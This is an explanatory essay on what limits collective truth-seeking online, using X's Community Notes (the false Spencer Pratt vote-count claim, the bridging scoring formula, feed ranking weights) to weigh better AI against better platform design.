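# Better AI or Better Platforms: What Limits Collective Truth-Seeking

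## What the dispute is about

Collective truth-seeking is how a society finds, checks and spreads true claims and drops false ones. Courts, newsrooms and laboratories have long done much of this work. Social media companies now play a large part too, because they choose which claims reach whom. Some researchers expect advanced AI to make the whole process much better. Others answer that the useful improvements need little AI, and that the real limit is how platforms work and what they reward. Still others doubt that better AI or better platforms would help much on the questions where people least want to be corrected.

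### One false claim, five stages

On the evening of June 2, 2026, Los Angeles was counting votes in its mayoral primary. At about 8:35 p.m., news sites that use Associated Press totals showed about 24,800 new votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, the Republican favorite. Somebody took a screenshot, and over the next few days the claim that Pratt "got 0 out of 24,000 votes" spread across X, helped by a member of Congress and X's owner, Elon Musk.

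The claim was false. McCullough (2026), in *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes*, reports that the AP's automated feed picked up new totals for one group of candidates exactly one minute before it picked up the totals for Pratt's group. In the full update, he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

A correction helps here only if five things happen. Somebody notices the post and doubts it. Somebody writes a correction. Other people judge whether it is sound. The platform shows it to those who see the post, and those readers take it in.

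On X, most of this happens through Community Notes. Volunteers propose short notes on posts, and a note appears publicly only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues) describes how the project started with a team of under ten people. It became the standard example in this dispute because it ran for years before any language model wrote notes for it, and because Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

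In the Pratt case, noticing and writing went well. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined the public data as of June 10 and found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one were accurate and cited sources such as the county's results page. AI programs had written 13 of them. The evidence against the claim was very strong. Even the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had checked the county records and called the claim false.

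None of the 60 notes appeared, because the many raters who looked at them disagreed. The last two stages therefore never began, while the 29 posts received about 25 million views.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the stage of a process whose improvement would raise the final result most. The final result here is the number of people who met the false claim and came away knowing it was false. For the Pratt posts the bottleneck was judging, and a fifty-second accurate note would have changed nothing. (Baxter does allow, speaking of such deadlocks in general, that a better note might change more minds. After 51 attempts that looks like a thin hope for this claim.)

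Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how lopsided this can get. Suppose people notice 80% of misleading posts, and 70% of those get an accurate note. Raters agree on 10% of the accurate notes. The platform gets each agreed note to half of the people who see the post, and half of those take it in. The share of the audience that ends up corrected is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

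A perfect writer, human or machine, would never miss a post that somebody has noticed. That would raise the 70% to 100% and the total from 1.4% to 2%. Perfect judging would raise the total to 14%. Improving a stage can multiply the total by at most one divided by that stage's current pass rate, so improving a stage that already passes most of what reaches it can raise the total only slightly.

Pass rates aren't the only limit, because stages also compete for people's time. According to Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of the notes still without a verdict have fewer than that. If raters supply 1,000 ratings in a day, at most 100 notes can reach the public that day, whether writers propose 200 or 2,000. Extra notes could even do harm by spreading the ratings more thinly. A writer can partly avoid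 this problem by proposing only notes that are likely to pass, and Miller and colleagues designed their AI writer with that in mind.

ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* puts the median lag between a misleading post and a helpful note at more than 15 hours, although most people see a post in its first few hours. Sources disagree about what causes the delay. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, attribute it to the wait for agreement between raters of different politics. R Street Institute's *Social media platforms have incentives to get the truth right* attributes it to drafting, which AI can do almost instantly. Instant drafting would cut a 15-hour delay to three hours if drafting takes twelve of those hours, but only to fourteen if it takes one.

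One field test gives some support to the first diagnosis. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an AI writer's successful notes took a median of 7.38 hours to reach the public, compared with 5.90 hours for human notes. But AI writers submit later than humans and so collect fewer ratings, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

For some posts, no version of this process is fast enough. GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) describes a false headline that an account with more than 850,000 followers shared one morning in April 2025. Stock markets swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 that morning. A correction would have had to clear all five stages in a couple of minutes to make a difference.

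The bottleneck also differs from post to post. DiResta finds that Community Notes works very well on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, where no political camp has a stake in the lie. Raters readily agree about these, so the main limit may be a shortage of people willing to write notes. By Miller and colleagues' count, AI writers wrote all the publicly shown notes on 42% of the posts that had any in June 2026. Without the AI writers, those posts would probably have had no public note.

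### What the feed does in the meantime

While volunteers write and rate, the post keeps spreading, and how far it spreads depends on the platform's ranking rules. Those rules are part of the information infrastructure, which in this dispute means the platforms, ranking rules, rewards and institutions through which claims reach people.

Most large platforms use engagement ranking, which means they order a feed by predicted clicks, replies, likes and shares. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. A company may care about next year's revenue, or even about civic health, but it has no good way to measure how one post at one moment affects either, while it can see whether the user clicked. Clicks are also worth money. Another Knight Institute essay points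 out that companies tune feeds for the attention they can sell to advertisers.

X has published enough of its code to show the mechanics. When a user opens the main feed, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. A model then estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the final score as

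S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight that X gives to that action. In the version from 2023 a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply cut to 5.0.

The two halves of that formula are different kinds of thing, as Li and Gao stress. The probabilities are forecasts, and a better model makes them more accurate. The weights are a decision by the company. Take two made-up posts:

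| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Chance of a like | Score, reply = 13.5 | Score, reply = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 0.37 | 0.33 |

A ranks above B under the old reply weight, but switching to the new one, with the other two weights unchanged, puts B above A. The forecasts are the same in both columns, so advances in AI played no part in the change. The sum also has no term for whether a post is true. X subtracts points when it predicts that a user will block, mute or report, but a false post that its audience enjoys will lose few points this way.

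### Three meanings of "AI"

People on different sides of this argument often use "AI" to mean different things, which causes much of their apparent disagreement.

The simplest is ordinary statistical learning. A program given only a table of which viewers liked which videos can find that two hidden qualities explain most of the pattern (a person might recognise them as "funny" and "informative"). It can then guess how a viewer will react to a video she has never seen. This technique, called matrix factorization, became well known through a contest that Netflix opened in 2006. Community Notes uses a related method to work out which raters tend to disagree.

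The models that rank feeds produce the probabilities in X's formula. They are large, costly systems that predict behaviour after learning from an enormous record of what users did. They don't research claims or explain anything.

By "advanced AI", people in this dispute mean large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can research, write and converse. Somebody who says that better truth-seeking "needs no advanced AI" is claiming only that it doesn't need language models. That claim is compatible with heavy use of statistics, and with keeping the ranking models but changing what they are optimized for.

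Ranking models and language models are becoming harder to tell apart. X (2026) describes its current ranking model as an adaptation of Grok-1, an earlier language model from Musk's AI company xAI, although the adapted version reads a user's history of likes and replies and outputs probabilities. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code also uses Grok itself to annotate and moderate posts, which affects ranking, and they quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with its recommendation systems. It is no longer clear whether a feed built this way needs advanced AI, but it is mostly clear for the cases in dispute so far.

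AI for epistemics is work on AI systems and AI-based tools meant to help people reach true beliefs. It includes training a chatbot to give more accurate answers and building a browser tool that flags misleading citations.

### The three answers

Advocates of better platforms argue that we lack feeds, rewards and institutions that favour true claims, and that people could build these now with modest tools. Advocates of better AI argue that finding out what is true and explaining it well takes skill and hours that nobody can spare for most claims, and that AI is making this work much quicker and easier. A third view is that the limit is people's motives, because many don't want a correction that hurts their side, however good it is and wherever it appears.

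Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which makes a case for the AI route, grants that political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs today and won't go away by themselves. A later Forethought essay, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, goes further, saying that the quality of AI models was the central bottleneck for epistemic tools two years earlier but is much less so now. It describes development effort as the bigger constraint today and says adoption and trust are likely to matter more as AI takes over the building. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) imagines something like Community Notes for the entire web and suspects that the social side will limit it more than the technical side. This brings its authors, who are enthusiastic about AI, some way towards the platform-design view.

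The Pratt rumor offers some evidence for each camp. DiResta observes that many of the accounts that spread it earn money from their posts, while the people who write and rate notes earn nothing. That difference is part of the platform's design. The raters' refusal to agree on a matter of public record seems to stem from motive. The evidence on AI is mixed. Machines wrote thirteen accurate notes, but X's own AI drafting tool at first produced a note that supported the rumor, because it had checked that the screenshot was real but not the count behind it.

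So one case can't settle the dispute, but the three answers predict different things. If skilled labour is the limit, adding capable AI to an otherwise unchanged platform should improve results a lot. If design is the limit, changing the ranking rules or the rewards while keeping the same AI should bring larger gains. If motives are the limit, both kinds of change should help with scams and fake videos but make little progress on subjects like election fraud. X began something close to a test of the first prediction in September 2025, when it let AI programs propose notes but left people to judge them.

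## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes uses a formula that combines the volunteers' ratings to decide which notes to show, including those written by programs. The core of the formula dates from 2021 and 2022, when X was still Twitter and Community Notes was a small pilot called Birdwatch.

### From mock-ups to launch

Keith Coleman, the executive who led Community Notes, traces the idea to the end of 2019. At the time, platforms relied on their own staff or on partner news organizations to decide what was misleading. As Baxter and colleagues recall, a check often took several days, a small staff could cover few posts, and many people didn't want a technology or media company making the decision. Wikipedia had shown that volunteers could work quickly and in large numbers, but it was less clear whether people on opposite political sides would trust what volunteers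 wrote.

The team mocked up posts with notes beneath them and showed the mock-ups to hundreds of people from across the political spectrum. One of the first two designs did so well that the team suspected a fluke, but it did well again when they repeated the test with posts about Covid, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump. People liked that each note addressed the particular post and cited sources.

The pilot opened in January 2021 with 500 contributors, whereas new features at Twitter usually started with around 1% of users, or a couple of million people. Ordinary users saw no notes at first, and contributors had to visit a separate site to read them. The team was so unsure what people would write that it considered putting an animation of a burning dumpster at the top of the page. The pilot stayed at 10,000 contributors or fewer for a long time, so the team could read a good share of the notes.

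In this first version, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of the people who rated it called it helpful. The program had fewer than 20 lines of code, according to Poynter (2022), a journalism institute that followed the pilot. In February 2021, weeks into the pilot, Poynter (2021) described a note that cited a real *Time* article as evidence that a "cabal" had swung the 2020 election to Joe Biden, although the article was about people protecting the integrity of the vote. The program gave the note a helpfulness score of 0.68, and most users who rated notes of this kind called them helpful. A high threshold gives some protection against such notes, but if most of the people who rate a note share its error, counting their votes mainly measures how popular the error is.

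Counting was also easy to game, because Twitter published both the code and the ratings. The team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, the method Google uses to rank web pages. It built and compared several kinds of algorithm and eventually chose bridging, which performed best. Everything had to run on public data, so the team could use only the ratings, not likes or reposts, to work out who agreed with whom.

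One of the most important changes, making contributors anonymous, didn't involve the algorithm. The first design showed contributors' names on their notes because the team thought readers would want to know who wrote them. Contributors disliked the idea of having their name under a tweet from the President, so the team rebuilt the whole product to be anonymous. Coleman says the team was surprised to find that notes were more convincing when they relied only on their sources.

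The team also tried many designs for the box around the note. The first was orange, with the heading "This is misleading information". In 2021, people who saw a box on a tweet assumed that Twitter had written it, and the team had one line of text to correct that impression. They eventually settled on a calmer blue and the words "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". Team members still avoid the phrase "fact check".

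The company also gave up the power to promote or demote individual notes, and the team says it has never changed a note's status. If something goes wrong, the company can shut down the whole system to repair it, or remove a note that breaks the platform's general rules. Contributors have to earn the right to write notes. Under rules Twitter announced in 2022, a newcomer starts with a score of zero and must raise it to five by reliably rating other people's notes.

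About 20% of people in the US could see notes for some months before the full American launch in October 2022. The worldwide launch followed in December, three years after the idea first came up.

### How the formula works

Bridging is easy if a platform knows which camp everyone belongs to, because it can rank each item by its approval rate in the camp that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used this method, among others, to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could accept.

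Community Notes doesn't ask raters about their politics, so it has to infer which camp they belong to from their ratings. Meta, which has adopted X's published algorithm, explains the idea with three sports fans. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes on football videos helpful, and Maria rates all five unhelpful. Later, all three rate a new note helpful. Maria's approval is more informative than Alex and Harshita's continued agreement, because she had disagreed with them on all five earlier notes.

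Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, turned this idea into a formula. Imagine a huge table with one row per rater and one column per note, mostly empty because nobody rates more than a tiny fraction of the notes. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. ("Somewhat helpful" now counts as 0.5.) The formula predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

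- μ is how readily raters in general say "helpful".
- iᵤ is how generous this particular rater is, compared with the others.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's viewpoint, both as positive or negative numbers. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the prediction. If the signs differ, it lowers the prediction.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, meaning the helpfulness that is left over once the other terms have explained what they can.

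Community Notes uses only iₙ, which is the same for every reader, as the note's score. A streaming service with the same formula would use the prediction itself to estimate what Alex will enjoy.

Suppose μ is 0.25 and two raters each have an iᵤ of 0.10. The note leans one way (fₙ = 0.5), and the first rater leans the same way (fᵤ = 0.8). Before iₙ is added, the formula predicts that her rating will be 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.75. If she rates the note "helpful", which counts as 1, the residual, or unexplained part, is 0.25. The second rater leans the other way (fᵤ = −0.8), so his predicted rating is −0.05, and a "helpful" from him leaves a residual of 1.05. The residual is what can raise iₙ, so his approval counts about four times as much as hers.

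Nobody knows these values in advance. A computer finds all of them together, by searching for the set that makes the following sum over all ratings as small as possible:

(r − r̂)² + 0.15 (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part is the squared error of the prediction. The rest is a penalty on large values, a standard technique called regularization, which keeps a handful of ratings from having too much influence on the model. The penalty on the intercepts is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible. A note gets a high iₙ only if raters with different viewpoints approved of it. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties this way because they worried more about showing a bad note than about missing a good one.

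A note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear in public. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists further conditions in the current core model: fₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and "helpful" ratings must outnumber "not helpful" ones by a minimum margin. The 2022 version labeled a note "not helpful" if it scored −0.08 or less. Notes that scored between the two thresholds stayed in Needs More Ratings, as most notes do.

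The 2022 version ran the fit twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. That removed about half of the raters. To stop raters from copying the verdict, it judged them only on ratings that were among a note's first five and were made in its first 48 hours, before the data became public.

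The viewpoint numbers carry no political labels. Raters end up far apart if they keep disagreeing. But they disagree mostly about politics, and *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes the result as a hidden ideological dimension. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 135 million ratings with data on political positions in 13 countries.

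The model describes each viewpoint with a single number, so it can represent disagreement along only one dimension. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second number in the pilot, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more dimensions as the data grew. The fit now covers about three million notes and 1.5 million raters, but *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's official version still uses one dimension.

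### Two camps and two notes

To see how this differs from voting, suppose a politician misquotes a budget figure and 100 people rate two proposed notes. Ninety of the raters dislike the politician and ten like him. One note calls him a serial liar, and the other gives the correct figure and links to the budget table.

| | Large camp (90 raters) | Small camp (10 raters) | Share of all votes | Predicted approval halfway between the camps |
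|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult note | 90 helpful | 0 helpful | 90% | 50% |
| Budget note | 72 helpful | 8 helpful | 80% | 80% |

The old 84% rule would publish the insult note and hold back the budget note, and bridging does the reverse. If the large camp is at fᵤ = 1 and the small camp at fᵤ = −1, and we leave out the penalties for now, the insult note's ratings fit perfectly with fₙ = 0.5 and a base of 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one. The budget note has fₙ = 0 and a base of 0.8. If general generosity (μ + iᵤ) accounts for 0.35 of each base, the insult note scores 0.15 and the budget note 0.45, so only the budget note clears the 0.40 threshold.

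Wojcik and colleagues tested both methods on Twitter users outside the pilot. In a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, those who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than those who saw no note. Those who saw a note chosen by the new formula were 41% less likely to agree. Democrats found the formula's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the 84% rule's, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

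The gap between 22% and 41% probably overstates the new formula's advantage. The team used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, so part of the winner's lead may have been luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the formula's effect was 26%. That survey didn't retest the 84% rule, and it also included notes that scored too low for public display, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. Bridging seems to have beaten voting, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

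### Why good notes wait

The penalty on iₙ has a second effect, which Laprevotte works out. Call a note's average residual r̄. This is the average of what is left of its ratings after subtracting generosity and viewpoint. With k ratings, the value of iₙ that minimizes the penalized sum is

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

It is as if every note began life with almost nine extra ratings, all of them exactly as lukewarm as the formula predicts. (The 8.97 is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, which works out at about 60.) As real ratings come in, these phantom ones matter less. Reaching 0.40 therefore requires an average residual of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k):

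| Ratings on the note (k) | Average residual needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

Five ratings are practically never enough. The average residual would have to be 1.12, and since a rating can't exceed 1, the formula would have to have predicted ratings below zero. With ten ratings, a note can be shown if nearly everyone approves and the raters are hard to please, which fits the effective minimum of ten that Miller and colleagues report. The budget note from the toy case, with its average residual of 0.45, would need 72 ratings. With 50, it would not yet be shown, even though the raters' opinion of it would be the same.

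Waiting for more ratings makes it less likely that a mediocre note is shown because its first few raters happened to like it. If half of all raters would call a note helpful, the chance that its first five raters all approve is 1 in 32. Among 3,000 such notes, about 94 would begin with five straight approvals, but only about three would begin with ten. Waiting also makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through.

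The drawback is that many notes never get the ratings they need to be shown. Laprevotte, who proposes a different rule for publishing notes, reran the core model on the public data and examined 529,847 notes in Needs More Ratings that missed only the 0.40 score threshold. Of these, 33.7% would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Most were unlikely to get them, since 69% of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old had received no ratings from established raters after their third day. His rerun only approximates X's system, but the pattern follows directly from the formula.

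Because iₙ works like an average, a rating with a residual below 0.40, even a "helpful" one, lowers the score of a note close to the bar. The first rater in the earlier example left a residual of 0.25, so her approval could keep a borderline note from appearing when it would have appeared without her rating. Laprevotte treats this as a defect. Approval from someone on the note's own side is weak evidence for the note, but it shouldn't count against it, and most volunteers would be surprised to learn that it can.

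### What X has added since

The core model is now one part of a larger system, in which X runs several variants of the matrix factorization and reconciles their results.

Later ratings can change whether a note qualifies, so X waits at least 30 minutes before showing a qualifying note, to gather more ratings. A statistical model can extend the wait to as much as three hours if it predicts that the note would later lose its status. Its inputs include how the "helpful" ratings divide between viewpoints, whether they arrived in a burst, and how other notes on the same post have fared. Once public, a note can still lose its place until two weeks after it was written, when its status locks.

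Another check uses the reasons that raters give. Raters can tag a note as "Incorrect", and the system estimates how likely each rater was to do so. If raters who seemed unlikely to use the tag use it surprisingly often, the system requires a higher score to show the note (X, 2025). This applies bridging to criticism by giving more weight to objections from raters who seemed unlikely to object.

In November 2025 X also added a "Gaussian scorer", which eases the volume problem because it can publish notes with fewer ratings once the core model has evaluated them. In Laprevotte's rerun, only 59% of the notes that X published met both the 0.40 threshold and the viewpoint limit. Part of the gap comes from differences between his version and X's, but the core thresholds are clearly no longer the only thing that determines which notes are shown.

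### What the system needed

The mathematics predates Birdwatch, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) traces it to work on recommender systems from 2003 to 2009, the era of the Netflix contest. The full model has about nine million parameters, far fewer than a language model, and X re-estimates them every hour. X publishes the code and each day's data, so anyone can run the scorer themselves.

The core model scores notes using only their ratings. It has no access to the text of the notes, the post, the sources or the facts, so replacing every note's text with a serial number would not change the scores if the ratings stayed the same. A later component does sort notes by topic, but the decision to show a note still depends on ratings.

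Community Notes depends on people doing a great deal of reading. If each of the 135 million ratings that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied took half a minute, they would represent more than 1.1 million hours of unpaid work, or about 560 years of full-time employment. Community Notes supports the claim that a useful system can work without advanced AI, but not that it can work without skilled labor, which volunteers supplied for free. The system also needed a company willing to put notes directly beneath its users' posts, including those of the White House, and to give up control over which notes appeared.

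### Why agreement is evidence of accuracy

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and the formula measures agreement, so neither directly tests whether the note is true. The notes still tend to be accurate. Baxter's explanation is that people who have disagreed a lot usually agree on a note only when it is very accurate.

An example with invented numbers shows why that is plausible. Half of the notes that favor camp A are accurate and half are false. Members of A approve of 90% of these notes, accurate or not. Members of B dislike what the notes imply, so they approve of 50% of the accurate ones and only 10% of the false ones. An A rater's approval is no evidence of accuracy, and the odds that the note is accurate stay even. If a B rater also approves, the odds rise to five to one, a probability of about 83%. The B rater has no partisan reason to approve, so the most likely reason is the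 evidence.

This depends on B raters spotting false notes better than chance and having something to lose by approving them. The test is weaker when nobody has a stake. Baxter says bridging works almost better on polarizing topics, because when everyone agrees on a subject, raters will accept a note that is slightly less well written or sourced. A mistake that both camps believe, such as a popular myth about nutrition, could pass easily.

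*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that ratings alone can't separate quality from ideology. Someone first has to choose a neutral point, and different choices give different rankings.

In the toy case, the budget note won because the calculation put zero, the neutral viewpoint, halfway between the two camps. Every individual rating would fit exactly as well if zero sat at the average rater's viewpoint, which is nine-tenths of the way toward the large camp because 90 of the 100 raters belong to it. Predicted approval at that point is 90% for the insult note and 80% for the budget note, so the insult note would win. In practice, the penalties in the formula help determine where zero falls, which is why Gamba and colleagues regard tuning them as a choice about whose preferences define quality.

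They compare this to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. When many jurors vote independently, the majority is almost certain to be right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely to be wrong. Community Notes likewise recovers the truth if the raters are unbiased on average. As the pool becomes lopsided, the ranking increasingly favors the notes that satisfy the most raters, which is close to the vote count that bridging replaced.

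The pool of raters may not be balanced. Volunteers select themselves, and *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of them supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. The "camps" therefore reflect divisions among the heaviest users of Community Notes, and may not match those in the wider public. The 2022 rule that dropped raters who often disagreed with the provisional verdicts could worsen the imbalance, since a person who was right when the pool was wrong would have counted as unreliable. Coordinated accounts can also fake agreement across camps.

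None of this makes false notes common. The design leaves much more room for another error, which is showing no note when one is needed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes undermoderates polarizing content by design, and the 51 accurate notes on the Pratt rumor that never appeared are a clear example. Coleman defends the choice, saying that a correct note people see as unfair may inform nobody and may reduce the trust the system needs elsewhere.

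That argument is strongest for readers who think like the raters. But most people who see a post have never rated a note, and some don't take a side in the dispute. Someone who saw the Pratt posts and had no opinion on the Los Angeles mayoral race might well have accepted a link to the county's results page.

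## The case that platform design holds truth-seeking back

People who doubt that AI is the missing ingredient often start from Community Notes. Their argument runs like this:

1. The most admired recent improvement in how social media handles false claims needed no language model.
2. Platforms could have built something like it years earlier, because the statistics were old and smaller systems already worked in a similar way.
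3. They didn't, because they earn money from attention and had made nobody responsible for the work.
4. If platforms got a better AI model and changed nothing else, they would use it to hold people's attention more effectively.

If that is right, the urgent work is on ranking rules, rewards and institutions, and better models can wait.

One of the plainest statements of this view is a comment under *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter calls Community Notes "probably the most successful recent thing in this category" and says it isn't what most people think of when they hear "AI for epistemics". But the commenter concludes only that dumb algorithms "can be part of the puzzle", which is much weaker than saying AI isn't needed.

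The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. Their book on overhyped AI has a chapter on why AI can't fix social media, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Snake Oil*, an interview about the book, discusses their idea that overhyped AI products appeal to broken institutions. In AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, they recall that when Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018 about troll accounts, election interference, fake news, terrorism and hate speech, he said each time that AI tools would take care of the problem. Most of the lawmakers seemed to accept that. Meta later turned to volunteers and X's formula to deal with false claims. The episode fits the argument well, although AI could do far less in 2018 than it can now.

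### Buterin on Community Notes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reviewed the system in a 2023 essay, *What do I think about Community Notes?* He called it "impressively useful, even under contentious conditions", according to Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter’s Community Notes*. Coleman posted part of the essay, and Musk shared it with his followers.

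Buterin thinks the usual ways of fighting misinformation assume an authority that knows what is true and imposes its judgment on everyone else. Community Notes has no such authority, and he judged it "surprisingly close" to what he calls credible neutrality, meaning that a mechanism doesn't favor or penalize anyone in particular.

He also read some of the notes that the formula scored highest. The novelist Stephen King had tweeted that Covid was killing over 1,000 people a day, and one note pointed out that the figure covered a much longer period. The correction was awkward for people who wanted stricter Covid measures, but it still won broad approval. He found mostly partisan attacks at the extremes of the viewpoint scale.

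Buterin would like cleaner mathematics, and he regrets that users who dislike the formula can't apply a different one to the same posts. Neither change needs a language model. But praising one mechanism is not the same as arguing that AI has little to add.

Some people dispute that Community Notes is a success. Alex Mahadevan told Poynter (2023) that 60% of the most-rated notes weren't public, which made this kind of fact-checking "essentially non-existent". Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, said that the company used to combine notes with its own labels but had now put "all of its eggs in the basket of Birdwatch", which he called a failure. Buterin answers that it is better to let ten misleading tweets pass than to put one unfair note on a tweet.

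Both critics reject the first step of the argument, but they object to a publication threshold and a company's decision to drop its own labels, both of which are also matters of design.

### Bridging before Community Notes

There is good evidence that platforms could have done this earlier. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Opinion Space, a 2010 project that plotted comments on a two-dimensional map according to how participants had rated them.

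YourView, a non-profit forum for debating policy, ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) explain how it gave each participant a credibility score. The score rose when people who disagreed with her about an issue rated her comments well, and it rose more if those people were credible themselves. For each proposal, the site published both the plain share of participants in favor and a "Public Wisdom" share that gave the most weight to the most credible participants.

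Polis, which launched in 2014, asks people to agree or disagree with short statements, sorts them into two to five groups by how they voted, and scores each statement by multiplying its levels of support in all the groups. If there are two groups of equal size, one statement might have 95% support in one group and 35% in the other, while a second has 60% in both. The first would win an ordinary vote by 65% to 60%, but the second wins on Polis's measure by 0.36 to 0.33. Taiwan used Polis to look for compromises on issues such as technology regulation, and Weyl and colleagues say Polis inspired the formula behind Community Notes.

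The idea and the mathematics were available years before Birdwatch. But the earlier systems served people who had chosen to discuss policy with each other. Community Notes had to work under posts whose authors didn't want a note, with all its data open to anyone who wanted to game it. Its team settled on bridging and anonymity only after long trial and error, and a platform that had started in 2012 might have needed several years too.

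Twitter gave a few people the time and freedom to find out. According to Baxter and colleagues, the company ran the pilot as a "thermal project", a special status that let the team release unpolished prototypes to a small group of willing users. A consultant from the University of Chicago helped run a board of academic advisers, whose research suggested starting small and building up norms, as one would for a community like Wikipedia. This fits the claim that nobody had been responsible for the work before.

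### What attention pays for

Ovadya and Thorburn describe a "bias toward division" in systems that reward attention. Because attention brings money and power, the way these systems rank content affects what people write as well as what they see. News outlets need clicks to survive, and people who write online messages for politicians say they have to use inflammatory language to compete. A better fact-checking model would not change these incentives.

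Ovadya and Thorburn expect large platforms to adopt bridging only if it is profitable or costs them nothing, or if they face sustained outside pressure. Bridging could reduce moderation costs and keep users longer, but it might also cut engagement and growth in the short term. They think a monopoly could sustain bridging most easily, because a platform with competitors would be at a disadvantage if it gave up some of its users' attention.

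However, Twitter earned most of its revenue from advertising when it built Community Notes, so a platform that makes money from attention can still make some improvements. This is probably because a note appears beneath a post and doesn't change how the feed is ranked. Changing the ranking formula would put far more revenue at risk, but companies have experimented with that too. Internal Facebook documents describe tests of signals that identify positive conversations between different kinds of people.

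When X adapted a language model to rank posts, it still used the model to predict likes and replies. This supports the last step of the argument, at least for ranking.

But others besides the platform can use AI. A volunteer who uses it to find a source for a note doesn't earn anything from clicks, and neither does a reader who asks a chatbot whether a post is true. The argument's last step doesn't cover either of them, and extending it to them would require showing that the platform controls every way AI could help.

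### Two plans for changing the feed

Ovadya and Thorburn want platforms to apply bridging to whole feeds. In X's formula, this would mean adding a term to the weighted sum, such as the predicted chance that people who usually disagree will both approve of a post. If the new term had a weight of 0.5, a post with an engagement score of 0.42 and a 5% chance of such approval would score 0.445. A post with an engagement score of 0.37 and a 30% chance would score 0.52 and move ahead of it. The company would still choose the weight, and could set it close to zero.

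Approval across divides is one possible signal. A platform could also ask a few users how warmly they feel towards each of the two main parties, on a scale from 0 to 100, and link the answers to the posts they had just seen. A model could then estimate which posts tend to narrow the gap between the two ratings. The number of posts people see from the other side is a poor signal, because some research finds that seeing more of them makes relations worse.

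Weyl and colleagues would change the labels, the ranking and the source of income. Their worry is that people mistake a post that is popular in one community for what everybody thinks. Each post would therefore carry a label that shows which of the reader's communities broadly accept it and which are arguing about it. The ranking score within a community would be

interest × the larger of (agreement across the community, association with one side of a debate)

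A post with an interest of 0.8 that is typical of one faction (0.9) scores 0.72. It ranks above a post that unites the community (0.9) but has an interest of only 0.5, which scores 0.45. Divisive posts can therefore still rank high under the plan, but it labels them and makes leading posts from the other side easy to find.

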